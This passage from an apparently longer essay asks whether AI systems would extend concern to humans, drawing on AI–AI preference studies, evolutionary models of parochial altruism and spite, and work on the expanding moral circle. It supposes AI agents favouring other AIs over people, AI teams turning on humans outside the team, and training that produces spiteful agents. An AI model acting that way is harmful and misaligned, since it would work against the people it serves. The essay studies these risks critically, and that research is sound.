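A model might also favour other AI systems simply because it prefers their writing style. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to choose between pairs of consumer products, scientific papers or films based on their descriptions. Both descriptions in a pair were of the same item, but a person had written one and a language model the other. They used 109 products, 100 papers and 250 films, and presented each pair in both orders. The prompts did not identify who had written each description.

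For comparison, 13 human research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who the writers were. When GPT-4 was the writer, the AI-written description won this often:

| Item | Language models choosing | Humans choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The gap makes it less likely that the models were simply choosing better descriptions, but there were few human judges, and their taste is an imperfect measure of quality. With GPT-3.5 as the writer, the gap disappeared for films, where models chose the AI-written description 56% of the time and humans 57%. Laurito and colleagues suggest that the models may have reacted against signs of a human writer's race, class or nationality, rather than against human writing in general. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) accepts that the models could be responding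 to "stylistic regularities" in AI-written text and agrees that larger human comparisons are needed.

If the models were favouring themselves, each should have liked its own descriptions more than the other models did. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this with the same data, adjusting for how much models in general liked each model's descriptions and how much each chooser favoured AI-written text. The estimated preference for a model's own text was then 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). The test had a 97% chance of detecting a 5-point preference, but could easily have missed one below about 3 points.

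GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models from the same company, did not especially favor each other's text either. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he acknowledges that the question bears on his business. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

Studies that use language models as judges have found more varied results. Xu, Li and Jiang, in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, examine self-preference in hiring, where applicants may use a model to polish their CVs and employers may use one to assess them. Żatuchin reports that the bias they found differed between models. He also describes a study by Yang and colleagues in which 20 models judged pairs of equally good texts. Eight favoured their own and nine favoured the other. Awuni and colleagues, who never let a model judge its own output, found that models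 favoured others from the same family by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

Much of this self-preference could come from familiarity. Chen and colleagues found that rewriting both answers in the same style reduced it by between a third and a half. Style cannot explain all of it, because Chae and colleagues found that merely labelling a text as the judge's own changed the text's score. Even that does not show that a model cares what happens to its copies, because a judge can overrate a text without wanting anything for its writer.

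A preference for AI-written text could still harm people. Laurito and colleagues describe a future in which people lose business because AI agents prefer one another's offers and trade mainly among themselves. If the agents prefer these offers only for their style, a person could avoid the loss by having a model write her offer. That would not help her if the agents valued other AI systems for their own sake and knew she was human.

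### Where humans stand

An AI system shares no parameters with humans, and it has much less reason to expect that a human will choose as it does than that a copy will. It could also tell its copies from humans far more reliably than a child can tell a biological brother from an adopted one. The imprecision in recognizing kin that may have widened human kindness might therefore do little to extend an AI's concern to humans.

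*Human Values Are Contingent* gives another reason for doubt. It suggests that human empathy began when our ancestors used their own brains as a template for predicting others, so that imagining someone else's pain became slightly painful. An AI does not start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about people as something unlike itself. This contrast may be overstated for language models, because developers usually build an assistant from a model that has already learned to predict human writing. What the model learned about human feelings may affect the assistant's behavior, but this does not mean the assistant shares those feelings.

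Reciprocity could cover humans as long as they have something to offer. At w = 0.9, an AI that gives up 1 to help a person gains on average if the help it gets in return is worth more than about 1.1. If that help is worth 3, the AI can expect 2.7 back. If the AI becomes able to do most of the work itself and the help is worth only 1, it can expect 0.9, which is less than it gives up, so a calculating AI would stop. People might keep some bargaining power after their labour lost its value, for instance by controlling electricity or legal permissions, but only while the AI could not get these without people.

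A developer can instead make benefits to humans count directly in training, by giving them a large s, whether or not people have anything to offer in return. This would reward helpful behaviour, though the model might still be helping only to get a high score. If it came to value people themselves, it could keep caring about them after they stopped being useful to it, as a friend can keep caring about someone who can no longer return favours.

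## Kindness within the group and hostility outside it

A soldier may spend the day trying to kill strangers and then give his life for comrades he loves. People who care only about their own group usually leave outsiders to fend for themselves, but they can also be hostile to them. Parochial altruism means making sacrifices for one's own group while being hostile to outsiders. If groups often fought one another, selection could have favoured the kindness and the hostility together.

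### Two traits that fail alone

Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, modelled how this could happen. In their simulations, one gene makes a person altruistic or not, and another makes her parochial or tolerant. This gives four types:

- Parochial altruists contribute to their group and fight outsiders.
- Tolerant altruists contribute but do not fight.
- Parochial non-altruists are hostile to outsiders but will not risk their lives.
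- Tolerant non-altruists contribute nothing and get on well with outsiders.

The population has 20 groups of 26 adults each. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce 0.02, which her whole group shares equally. Her own share is less than 0.001, so she ends up about 0.009 worse off. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 from every tolerant member of the other group, or 0.026 if all 26 are tolerant. A parochial person gets none of this. Within any group at peace, tolerant non-altruists therefore have the most children.

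Meetings between groups are more likely to turn hostile when either group has many parochial members. Hostility leads to war only if the groups are unevenly matched, because evenly matched groups avoid a damaging fight. The chance that a hostile meeting becomes a war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists, who do all the fighting. If they make up 60% of one group and 40% of the other, the chance is 20%. The war kills 14% of the fighters on both sides. If the stronger group wins, half of the weaker group's survivors die, and the winners' children take the empty places. Otherwise the war ends in a draw.

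In the model, neither altruism nor parochialism succeeds alone. Tolerant altruists don't fight, and because the model fixes the size of each group, a generous group at peace has no more children than a selfish one. Parochial people who aren't altruists lose the benefits of peaceful contact with outsiders and won't fight the enemies they make. But a group with many parochial altruists can destroy its neighbours and settle their land.

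Each parochial altruist would still expect to have more children if she were another type, even though her group would then be more likely to lose. Her sacrifice mostly helps other parochial altruists, because wars tend to break out between groups with many of them and groups with few. War thus produces a kind of assortment, although nobody in the model recognises kin or chooses partners.

The simulated populations spent most of their time near one of two states:

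| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists | about 15% | about 85% |
| Parochials | about 15% | about 85% |
| Parochial altruists | 4% | two thirds |
| Hostile meetings between groups | 24% | three quarters |

Chance events occasionally moved a population from one state to the other, sometimes in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Larger groups and more migration made parochial altruists rarer by reducing the differences between groups.

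Choi and Bowles deliberately made conditions hard for altruism by leaving out kin selection and not letting prosperous groups send out extra migrants in peacetime. Their model therefore shows that war could have been enough to spread altruism, but not that war was necessary. They also acknowledge that there is no evidence that the two genes exist.

### How often did ancestral groups fight?

In the warlike state, 3.6% of the population died in war each generation. *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (Bowles, 2009) compiles evidence on real hunter-gatherers. Across 15 sets of archaeological remains and eight populations that anthropologists or historians had described, war caused 14% of deaths on average, ranging from none at Gobero in Niger to 46% at a burial site in Nubia.

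He also calculated how large a sacrifice war could sustain. In his model, a group fights another with probability k each generation. The loser disappears and the winner splits into two groups. Let v be the rate at which a larger share of altruists raises a group's chance of winning, F the proportion of genetic variation that lies between groups rather than within them, and n the size of a group. Altruism spreads when

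c < 2kv(F/(1 − F) + 1/n).

Here c is the number of offspring an altruist loses, on a scale where people leave one each on average. Suppose F = 0.08, n = 26 and v = 0.5. This value of v means that ten more altruists in every hundred members raise a group's chance of winning by five percentage points. If groups fight in 30% of generations, altruism can spread as long as c is below about 0.038. If they fight in only 10%, the limit falls to about 0.013, so the argument depends heavily on how common war was.

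Glowacki's *Myths About the Evolution of War* describes the dispute between researchers who think war shaped human evolution and those who think it is recent. The anthropologists Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg argued in 2013 that most killings in mobile forager bands were homicides rather than acts of war. Bowles defines war broadly, as any attempt by a coalition to injure one or more members of another group, and he expects that ambushes and revenge murders were typical. Revenge murders count toward his 14% figure, but they do little to spread altruism unless one group eventually loses land or dies out.

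Another problem is that ten of the 15 archaeological entries, including four from California, come from the last 8,300 years, so they are weak evidence about the tens of thousands of years before that. But the average could be more than three times too high, and the true figure would still match the death rate in Choi and Bowles's warlike state. War may well have been frequent enough in some regions, but the evidence doesn't establish that it was frequent enough during most of human evolution.

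### Favouring insiders and harming outsiders

Modern experiments can test whether people combine kindness to insiders with hostility to outsiders, though they can't settle how often ancestral groups fought. Choi and Bowles cite an experiment in Papua New Guinea with members of two indigenous groups. One person received 10 kina, the local currency, and decided how much to give to a second person. A third person had 5 kina and could pay 1 to reduce the first person's money by 3, or 2 to reduce it by 6.

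The third person protected victims from their own group much more than other victims, whichever group the offender came from. Choi and Bowles add that when someone treated an insider meanly, subjects punished the offender more severely if the offender was an outsider. They think their model predicts this, since the punishment took three times as much from the outsider as the punisher paid, and so improved the group's relative position. Kinship can't explain the gifts in the experiment either. The recipient gained exactly what the giver lost, so rb could not exceed c even between identical twins.

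The pattern is less clear when the punisher is also the victim. Loustau, Glassman and colleagues (2024) report that victims punished outsiders more harshly in some studies and insiders more harshly in others, and that group membership made no clear difference in still others.

Real groups have histories that could explain why they treat each other badly, so psychologists also create "minimal" groups based only on a trivial distinction. In *Playing nice in the sandbox*, the distinction was which painters people preferred. Average trust was 0.559 before the researchers divided people into groups. Afterwards it was 0.573 towards insiders and 0.455 towards outsiders, so the division mainly reduced trust in outsiders, which is much milder than wanting to hurt them.

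Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) combined many such studies in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*. On average, people cooperated 0.32 standard deviations more with insiders than with outsiders. If decisions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen decision about an insider would be more generous than one about an outsider roughly 59% of the time. Balliet and colleagues concluded that the difference comes from favouring insiders rather than from treating outsiders worse.

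Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) found the same in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*. Their 18,411 participants could keep 10 units or give some to a partner, who received double the amount given. On average, they gave 0.22 standard deviations more to compatriots than to foreigners or people of unknown nationality. But when Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024) reanalysed these data for *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, they found that 48% of participants favoured compatriots, while 32% were more generous to the others.

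These games are poor tests of hostility, because the worst a player can do is give nothing. The nasty-neighbour study used a contest in which players could take from each other. An attacker and a defender each had 10 units and chose how many to spend on the fight. Both lost whatever they spent, but an attacker who spent more than the defender took everything the defender had left. Participants from 51 countries spent more on fighting compatriots than on fighting foreigners, both in attack and in defence, although the researchers had expected them to spend less on fighting compatriots.

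In Kenya, the researchers ran the contest with several ethnic groups, including the Luo and the Kikuyu, who have a history of violent conflict. Despite this history, people did not fight the other group harder than their own. People in a British sample trusted compatriots more and also attacked them more.

This counts against the idea that people are generally more aggressive towards outsiders. It is a weaker objection to Choi and Bowles, because attackers in the contest kept whatever they took, so nobody was fighting for a group. Someone who wouldn't rob a foreigner for her own gain might still kill one to defend her village.

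### Expecting kindness from one's own

The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi offered an explanation of favouritism towards one's own group that doesn't involve war. In his account, people help members of their group because they expect other members to help them, though not necessarily the same ones they helped. They expect less help from outsiders but have no reason to hate them.

The analysis by Balliet and colleagues supports this. Favouritism was 0.42 standard deviations in games where each player's result depended on the other, but only 0.19 where one player decided what to give. It was also stronger when both players knew they belonged to the same group. If a player doesn't know that her partner belongs to her group, she has no special reason to be kind to him, so he has less reason to expect kindness from her.

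If people favour insiders to protect their reputation, they should stop when nobody can see them. The 42-nation study tested this. Participants were told that some of their choices would be published under a pseudonym and others kept private. They gave more in public, but favoured compatriots just as much in private. Romano, Balliet and colleagues (2017) had already reported in *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* that concern for reputation increases cooperation with outsiders as well as insiders.

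In the 42 nations, people expected compatriots to give more, and those expectations were associated with greater favouritism. A purely selfish player would not respond to such expectations, because keeping the money pays better whatever the partner does. The result makes more sense if people like to return kindness and expect more of it from their own group. Such a preference could have evolved through reciprocity and still be an intrinsic value.

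De Dreu and colleagues (2023) go further and argue that groups themselves can emerge from reciprocal cooperation, because people come to identify with a group whose members already help one another. Reciprocity therefore seems to explain everyday favouritism better than war does. It is less convincing for a fighter who expects to die, since he will not be there to receive any favours. War may still help explain that kind of sacrifice.

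### Sincere cooperation that excludes humans

Parochial altruists create a difficulty for the convergence argument even if war played little part in human evolution. They sacrifice their own interests for their group and would do so when nobody was watching, so by the usual test they value cooperation intrinsically. Yet in Choi and Bowles's model, outsiders are better off living next to tolerant, selfish people than next to parochial altruists. Each tolerant member of a group gains 0.026 from contact with 26 tolerant non-altruists, but she gains nothing from contact with 26 parochial altruists and may be killed.

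Suppose developers train AI systems in teams, and a team scores well by beating other teams. The systems might come to care about their teammates and help them even when it lowered their own scores. Researchers who saw this would have good evidence that selection had turned useful cooperation into an intrinsic value. But they would not know whether the systems cared about humans, or how the systems would treat a human who obstructed their team. The second premise of the argument could be true of these systems, and they could still be unsafe for anyone outside the team.

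Favouritism without hostility could also do harm. If an AI system had 100 units of electricity to divide between other AI systems and a town, every unit it gave to the systems would be one the town did not get, so it could leave the town with none without wishing anyone ill. The experiments that found little hostility towards outsiders are therefore only partly reassuring, especially since most gave neither side much power over the other.

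The boundary of a group can change, however. A taste in paintings was enough to create one, and Choi and Bowles note that teaching can redirect human parochialism or even override it. An AI system that had always worked in mixed teams might count its human colleagues as insiders, but favouritism towards colleagues gives no reason to expect the same concern for people who had never been on its team.

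## When selection favours spite

Spite means accepting a loss to harm someone else, with no later gain to oneself. For example, a man may spend more on a lawsuit than he could win because he wants to see his former business partner ruined. The hostility of parochial altruists at least helps their group, but spite can leave everyone involved worse off. Selection can still favour spite because selection depends on relative success, and someone who loses a little while a competitor loses a lot may end up better off than that competitor.

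### Spite, selfishness and punishment

A shopkeeper who sells below cost to bankrupt a competitor is selfish rather than spiteful, because he expects to raise his prices later. Punishing a cheat isn't spiteful either if the punisher only wants better treatment afterwards.

Like "altruism", "spite" has an evolutionary and a psychological meaning. In evolutionary biology, it is behaviour that lowers the reproductive success of both the actor and the victim, while in psychology it is a motive. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023, Center on Long-Term Risk) defines a spiteful agent as one that intrinsically values frustrating other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. This definition covers vengefulness and hatred of a particular group as well as general ill will.

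A vengeful person may be spiteful only in the psychological sense, because fear of her revenge may stop people from cheating her and so leave her with more offspring. An altruistic punisher is also psychologically spiteful if she wants cheats to suffer whether or not they reform.

### Harm among a few competitors

In 1970, Hamilton extended his rule from help to harm. He measured relatedness against the average for the whole population, including the actor, so an individual's relatedness to everyone in the population must add up to zero. Its relatedness to itself is 1, so its relatedness to the other N − 1 members adds up to −1, and a random other member has relatedness −1/(N − 1). If an act lowers the actor's reproductive success by c and the victim's by h, selection favours it when

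h/(N − 1) > c.

If h = 5 and c = 1, the left side is 1.25 in a population of five, so selection favours the harm. In a population of 101, the left side is 0.05, so selection works against the harm.

Suppose five animals have 20 young each, in a place where only five of the 100 young can survive. If one animal gives up 1 of its young to kill 5 of a neighbour's, it has 19 of the remaining 94 and can expect about 1.01 survivors instead of 1. If there were 101 animals and room for 101 young, the same act would lower its expected survivors to about 0.95, because the other 99 animals would get nearly all the benefit of the neighbour's loss.

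N in this condition is the number of competitors, which may be much smaller than the number of animals alive. Male fig wasps fight over the females inside a single fig, so they hardly compete with wasps in other figs. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, note that the fighting becomes much more intense as the number of males in a fig falls. The same applies to any contest for a fixed prize, because whatever one contestant loses is available to the others. With only two contestants, harm is worthwhile whenever h is larger than c.

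Hamilton's condition explains a harmful act, but not a desire to harm. A calculating animal could count its competitors and attack only when there were few. Another animal might want its competitors to do badly, giving each one's payoff a weight of −1/4. Both would attack in a group of five, but if the group grew to 101, only the second would keep attacking at a loss.

### Choosing whom to harm

Patel and colleagues argue that indiscriminate harm of this kind is selfish. The animal in the example ended up with 1.01 surviving young instead of 1, so it gained from the attack once the reduced competition is counted. On their definition, a spiteful act must leave the actor worse off overall, and selection can favour such an act only if the actor's relatives benefit.

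This requires the actor to choose its victims. Let Q₁ be the chance that the actor shares a gene with the victim, and Q₂ the chance that it shares the gene with the bystanders who benefit. The actor's relatedness to the victim, measured against the bystanders, is then

(Q₁ − Q₂)/(1 − Q₂).

If Q₁ is 0.25 and Q₂ is 0.5, relatedness is −0.5, so selection favours giving up 1 unit of fitness to inflict a loss of 5. An actor that attacks at random is, on average, as similar to its victims as to bystanders, so its relatedness to the victim is zero and it gains nothing through kin.

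Some parasitic wasps may meet this requirement. In *Copidosoma floridanum*, a mother can lay one male and one female egg in another insect, and each egg divides into many identical embryos. Some larvae become soldiers, which have large jaws and die without reproducing. Gardner, Hardy and colleagues (2007), in *Spiteful Soldiers and Sex Ratio Conflict in Polyembryonic Parasitoid Wasps*, calculated that soldiers should be mostly male if their job is to defend the brood, and mostly female if it is to change the ratio of sisters to brothers. Most are female, and they kill mainly their brothers, which leaves more food for their identical sisters. The soldiers seem to recognise relatives by a membrane around each larva, because attacks no longer depended on relatedness when experimenters removed it.

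Bacteria can harm some cells and spare others without recognising either. Some strains of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* release a toxin that spares other carriers of the toxin gene, because that gene is linked to one for immunity. Inglis, Brown and Buckling (2012), in *Spite versus Cheats*, mixed a toxin-producing strain with a susceptible one in starting proportions from 0.1% to 99.9%. After four days, the toxin had given producers the largest advantage at intermediate proportions. When producers are rare, most of the food freed by killing goes to other cells, and when they are common, there are few susceptible cells to kill.

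Biologists disagree about whether to call this spite. The soldier harms her brothers but helps her sisters, and Gardner and colleagues show that the same inequality can describe either spite or altruism. They call this "a semantic choice", but find "spite" more useful because harming and helping evolve under different conditions. Gardner and West point out in *Spite and the scale of competition* that local competition weakens selection for altruism between relatives but strengthens selection for spite. In *How to distinguish altruism from spite (and why we should bother)*, Krupp would classify acts by their immediate effects on the actor and the victim. By that rule, even the animal in the first example is spiteful.

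West and Gardner, in *Altruism, spite, and greenbeards*, list the existence of spite in nature among the debates that recent work has resolved. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, however, describes examples of evolutionary spite as extraordinarily rare, partly because it is hard to rule out a later benefit to the actor. However spite is defined, selection favours costly harm only where competitors are few or the harm spares the actor's relatives.

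### How spite can make offers fairer

Forber and Smead (2014), in *The evolution of fairness through spite*, found that spite can also promote fair behaviour. They used the ultimatum game, in which a responder can reject a proposer's division of a sum and leave both with nothing. In their main example, the proposer offers either half or only a tenth, and there are four types of player:

- Greedy players make unfair offers and accept them.
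- Spiteful players make unfair offers but reject them.
- Easy-going players make fair offers and accept anything.
- Fair-minded players make fair offers and reject unfair ones.

Forber and Smead then added negative assortment, which means that players meet other types more often than they would by chance. When a responder rejects an unfair offer, the responder loses 0.1 and the proposer loses 0.9. Spiteful players can therefore invade a greedy population when negative assortment is above 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. If a responder rejected a fair offer, both players would lose the same amount and the responder would gain no relative advantage. This makes fair proposers poor targets for spite, so they can survive among spiteful players.

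Forber and Smead ran 10,000 simulations with random starting populations, with these results:

| Negative assortment | All greedy | Fair-minded and easy-going | Spiteful and easy-going | Average share of fair offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 29% | 0% | 29% |
| 0.10 | 59% | 27% | 14% | 34% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 27% | 73% | 61% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 24% | 76% | 44% |

A small population of N individuals has negative assortment of 1/(N − 1), because nobody can play against themselves. The greedy outcome would therefore be unstable in a population of fewer than ten. Positive assortment, which favours altruism in other games, had almost no effect on how often populations became greedy.

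Spite mattered even more when offspring occasionally mutated into a random type. With these mutations, fair offers almost disappeared without negative assortment, but they made up 47% of all offers when negative assortment was 0.15.

However, this fairness lowers average payoffs. In the mixed population at 0.15, about 54% of players are spiteful. Players who take each role once get about 0.76 on average, whereas greedy players who accept one another's offers get 1. The spiteful players aren't enforcing a norm of fairness, since they make unfair offers themselves.

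### People who pay to harm others

People may reject a low offer in the ultimatum game out of fairness or spite, and the game alone cannot separate the two motives. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, compared people's rejections with their behaviour in a dictator game, where one person divides the money and the other has no say. In two large experiments, they found that some people who rejected low offers shared fairly in the dictator game, which suggests that they rejected out of fairness, while others were spiteful.

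Other experiments let people harm someone who has done nothing unfair. Zizzo and Oswald (2001) studied whether people would pay to destroy other players' money, and Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) studied the punishment of cooperators in 16 cities. Brañas-Garza and colleagues note that competitive, spiteful people do a significant amount of this punishment, and that it can eventually undermine cooperation. If people lose as much for cooperating as for defecting, punishment gives nobody a reason to cooperate. A willingness to make sacrifices to hurt others can therefore discourage either greed or generosity, depending on the setting.

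Revenge provides better evidence that people value harm intrinsically. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review which reports that people in economic games take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again, and that they match the punishment to the offence more than to its likely effect on future behaviour. Both findings are hard to explain if people only want to deter cheats, although some may be acting out of habit. Macé and colleagues think that vengefulness is almost universal in humans, but that a general desire to impose large losses on others is rare.

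### AI training that rewards beating others

Suppose two AI models have 20 points each, and one can give up 1 point to make the other lose 5. If training rewards a model's own points, the attack lowers its score to 19 and training discourages it. If training rewards the difference between the two scores, the attack turns a tie into a lead of 4 and training encourages it. A tournament in which developers keep only the winner also encourages the attack.

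In zero-sum self-play, a model trains against copies of itself in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. This is equivalent to a population of two, in which a model benefits from any attack that hurts its rival more than itself. A tournament with 101 models would not necessarily be safer, because although attacking a random rival would rarely be worthwhile, a model in second place stands to gain by attacking the leader if only the winner survives.

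Relative scoring rewards harm only when models can affect one another's scores. If developers give several models the same exam separately and keep the best, no model can gain by sabotaging another. Rewarding harm also doesn't necessarily produce spite. A chess program has to weaken its opponent's position to win, but it may want only to win, if it wants anything.

Macé and colleagues nevertheless argue that training could produce spite as an intrinsic value, and describe four ways this might happen:

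- Rivals might give way to a visibly spiteful agent because they believe it will accept large losses in a fight.
- Where harming others reliably raises an agent's score, training might produce an agent that values the harm itself.
- A model that learns from human examples might pick up the human habit of retaliating without benefit.
- A model might extend a limited tendency to punish far beyond the cases in which it was useful.

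The last of these could be hard to notice during training. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single defection forever. If nobody defects, nobody carries out the punishment, so training never penalises its harshness. The agents might first carry out the threat after deployment, when somebody defects by mistake.

Spite would also make destructive conflict more attractive. Suppose each side would lose 4 units in a fight, and one agent values each unit its rival loses at half a unit of its own. That agent would count the fight as a loss of only 2 units, so it would fight over smaller disagreements than a selfish agent would.

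Macé and colleagues suggest selecting models on absolute performance, replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, giving agents some reward for benefiting others, and filtering spiteful behaviour out of human examples. But developers may still want AI systems to punish uncooperative behaviour, which makes it hard to tell spite from justified deterrence. A less spiteful system might also be easier to exploit, although Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small.

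Their argument is theoretical, with no experiments, so it cannot show how often relative scoring produces a lasting desire to harm. The results from wasps, bacteria and human players cannot settle that either, because none of them involved training an AI model. A direct experiment would train some agents on relative scores and others on absolute scores, then tell both groups that rankings no longer mattered and let them give up points to lower another agent's score. Spiteful agents should still give up points to do harm, while agents that had only learned how to win should keep theirs.

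## The widening of moral concern in human history

Many people now think it is wrong to torture a foreigner or a dog, even one that could never do them any good. Philosophers use the term "moral circle" for the beings whose interests people count for their own sake, and this circle seems to have grown. People who once cared mainly about their own band or village came to feel loyal to whole nations, and many later accepted that all humans have rights. *Our Moral Fate*, Laughlin's interview with the philosopher Allen Buchanan, describes universal human rights as one great expansion of the circle and the inclusion of animals and other non-human things as a second, which is still under way. *Beyond the Expanding Circle* (Ruiz, 2026) calls this widening the dominant view of moral progress.

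This history could support the convergence argument. Selection left humans with a bias towards their own groups, but many people have come to care about outsiders. If they did so by recognising something that any intelligent agent would eventually recognise, an advanced AI system might recognise it too, but if their reasons were peculiar to humans, the history is weak evidence about AI.

### Reasoning, trade and institutions

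Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, quote Charles Darwin's suggestion that reason widened moral concern. Once tribes had united into nations, people would see that they ought to extend their sympathy to fellow citizens they had never met. After that, only "an artificial barrier" would stop them from extending it to everyone.

In *The Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Peter Singer argues that altruism began as a drive to protect kin and community, and that reasoning then carried it further. Someone who has to defend her conduct to her group can't just say that it benefits her, because the others have no reason to accept that. She needs a reason that gives her own interests no special weight, and she will then find it hard to explain why such reasons apply only inside the group. Singer (2004) similarly argues that strong feelings can't justify special obligations to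 fellow citizens, since most ethicists today don't accept special obligations to one's own race or religion, however strongly people once felt them.

If Singer is right, beings with nothing to offer should benefit as much as anyone else, as long as they have interests. But this reasoning needs some concern to start from. In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*, Singer (1997) asks students whether they would be obliged to wade into a pond to save a child, and then whether it would matter if the child were far away. Someone who felt no obligation to the nearby child could ignore the distant one without contradicting herself. A person can also become consistent by caring less about those nearby.

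The journalist Robert Wright emphasised mutual gain in *Nonzero* (2000). When two peoples trade regularly, each has more to lose by cheating the other, so both can gain by dealing fairly. Trade therefore gives people a reason to respect foreigners who have something to sell, but no reason to respect an animal that can't return a favour, unless the goodwill they learn in trade spreads further than their interests require.

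Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), attributes much of the decline in violence to institutions and literacy. Courts and police made private revenge less necessary, and reading helped people imagine lives unlike their own. He also credits trade and reasoning, and all of these explanations can be partly true. But a court can enforce a slaveholder's property rights as effectively as a slave's right to freedom. Institutions can help beings with nothing to offer only if lawmakers decide to protect them, and books can help them only if writers take an interest in them.

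### Markets, religion and fairness

*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) reports the best-known test of the link between trade and fairness. People in 15 populations, from hunter-gatherers to wage earners, decided how much money to share with an anonymous member of their own community. They played the dictator game, the ultimatum game, and a third game in which an onlooker could pay to punish a low offer. Henrich and colleagues measured market integration as the share of calories people bought rather than produced.

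People in more market-integrated communities made fairer offers. The statistical model predicts that people in a community that buys all its food and follows a world religion would offer more of the money than people in one that buys none of its food and follows a local religion. The predicted difference is roughly 23 percentage points in the dictator game, 20 in the ultimatum game and 11 in the game with an onlooker. The association with world religion did not appear in every game. People in larger communities punished more.

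Recipients in the dictator game can't reject an offer, so the higher offers from people in market societies suggest that they are doing more than avoiding rejection. Buchanan and Powell attribute the differences between societies to norms that spread where institutions help people cooperate with strangers, since nobody thinks these populations differ in their innate moral psychology.

However, Henrich and colleagues did not randomly assign communities to markets. Communities that already dealt fairly may have found it easier to trade, and missionaries, schools and merchants often arrived in the same places. People who buy their food may also be quicker to assume that a game about money calls for fairness. Because givers and recipients came from the same community, the results don't show that markets make people kinder to foreigners, let alone to animals.

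### Concern for those who cannot repay

Buchanan and Powell think that trade and other forms of self-interest cannot explain the whole change. Their best evidence is concern for beings without "strategic capacities", meaning those who can neither contribute to cooperation nor threaten to disrupt it. Many countries spend a lot on people with severe disabilities, even when money is short. Some have banned blood sports and research on great apes, and require slaughterhouses to reduce animals' pain and fear. People whose businesses suffered opposed such laws, and the animals could offer the laws' supporters nothing in return.

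The philosopher Philip Kitcher has tried to explain wider moral concern as prudence. As Buchanan and Powell describe his view, neglecting the world's poor has become dangerous because modern technology gives them new ways to retaliate violently. They reply that the harm done by global inequality falls mainly on the poor themselves, and that rich countries have little to fear from most of them. Animals can't retaliate at all, but Kitcher suggests that domestication brought some of them into a wider cooperative society. This doesn't explain why people would protect animals when using them without restraint is still profitable.

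Buchanan and Powell argue that wide moral concern can't be only a side effect of abilities that evolved for life in small groups, because humans had empathy and followed norms for tens of thousands of years before many of them showed much concern for outsiders. Wide concern also can't be explained simply by photographs and television making distant suffering feel close, because closeness doesn't guarantee concern. In the Rwandan genocide, most victims died within arm's reach of their killers, who were often their neighbours.

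This is good evidence that some people value others who can't repay them, but it doesn't show how much they would give up. Voting for an animal welfare law, for example, may raise the voter's food bill only slightly. Buchanan and Powell dismiss the idea that people display such kindness to attract mates, but they don't rule out that selection favoured it because it attracts other kinds of partners.

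### When concern recedes

Some water fleas grow spines and helmets, but only if they detect chemicals from predators while they are developing. The armour slows them down and takes energy to grow, so a flea in safe water is better off without it. Buchanan and Powell propose that hostility to outsiders works in a similar way. People become more hostile when they grow up with signs of danger, such as infectious disease, scarcity or attacks by other groups. Where such signs are rare, it is less risky for people to be inclusive, and they gain from trade, marriage and alliances with other groups.

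Buchanan and Powell therefore describe inclusive morality as a luxury good. The logarithmic example from the discussion of altruists and moral agents illustrates why wealth could matter so much. Suppose someone weights a stranger's payoff one hundredth as much as her own. If she has 10 units of wealth and the stranger has 2, she gives nothing. If she has 1,000, she gives about 8, which makes the stranger about five times as rich. But someone who puts no weight on the stranger's payoff will give nothing however rich she becomes. Buchanan and Powell likewise consider good conditions necessary but not sufficient for inclusive morality.

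A false belief in danger can have the same effect as real danger. Suppose a person gains 2 points by dealing with a harmless stranger and loses 30 by trusting a dangerous one. Avoiding strangers is the better policy if more than one in sixteen is dangerous. In the simulations by Delton and colleagues, selection favoured generosity because cheating a potential partner was the more serious mistake. Selection favours suspicion when it is worse to trust an enemy.

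Political leaders can exploit this. Buchanan and Powell describe a manual from Nazi Germany that told teachers to instil the Golden Rule in their pupils but make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades". Propaganda before the Rwandan genocide called Tutsis cockroaches. Buchanan and Powell see such language as indirect evidence of earlier progress, since propagandists wouldn't need to deny their victims' humanity if nobody thought it mattered. The Nazi manual is also a problem for Singer's explanation, because the pupils could learn to imagine themselves in someone else's place and still leave Jews out.

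In *Butchering Benevolence*, Sauer (2019) argues that Buchanan and Powell concede too much to conservatives who think human nature limits moral progress. If people need safety and plenty to be inclusive, they will probably be least inclusive when outsiders most need their help.

Faria, Anomaly and Willy (2024) consider loyalty to one's own group a virtue, and in *Enlightened Tribalism* they doubt that inclusive morality can last even in good times. They argue that people who help outsiders only when their own group benefits will tend to have more surviving children than people who help without any return, and will eventually outnumber them. They point out that the most cosmopolitan societies have some of the lowest birth rates. This argument works best if children keep their parents' values, but many don't, and an inclusive group with few children can persist by persuading other people's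 children to adopt its values. Faria and colleagues doubt that it would persuade enough of them. Buchanan and Powell explain how safety allows wide concern to develop, but they still need to explain why less generous competitors wouldn't replace the people who have it.

### One history or many?

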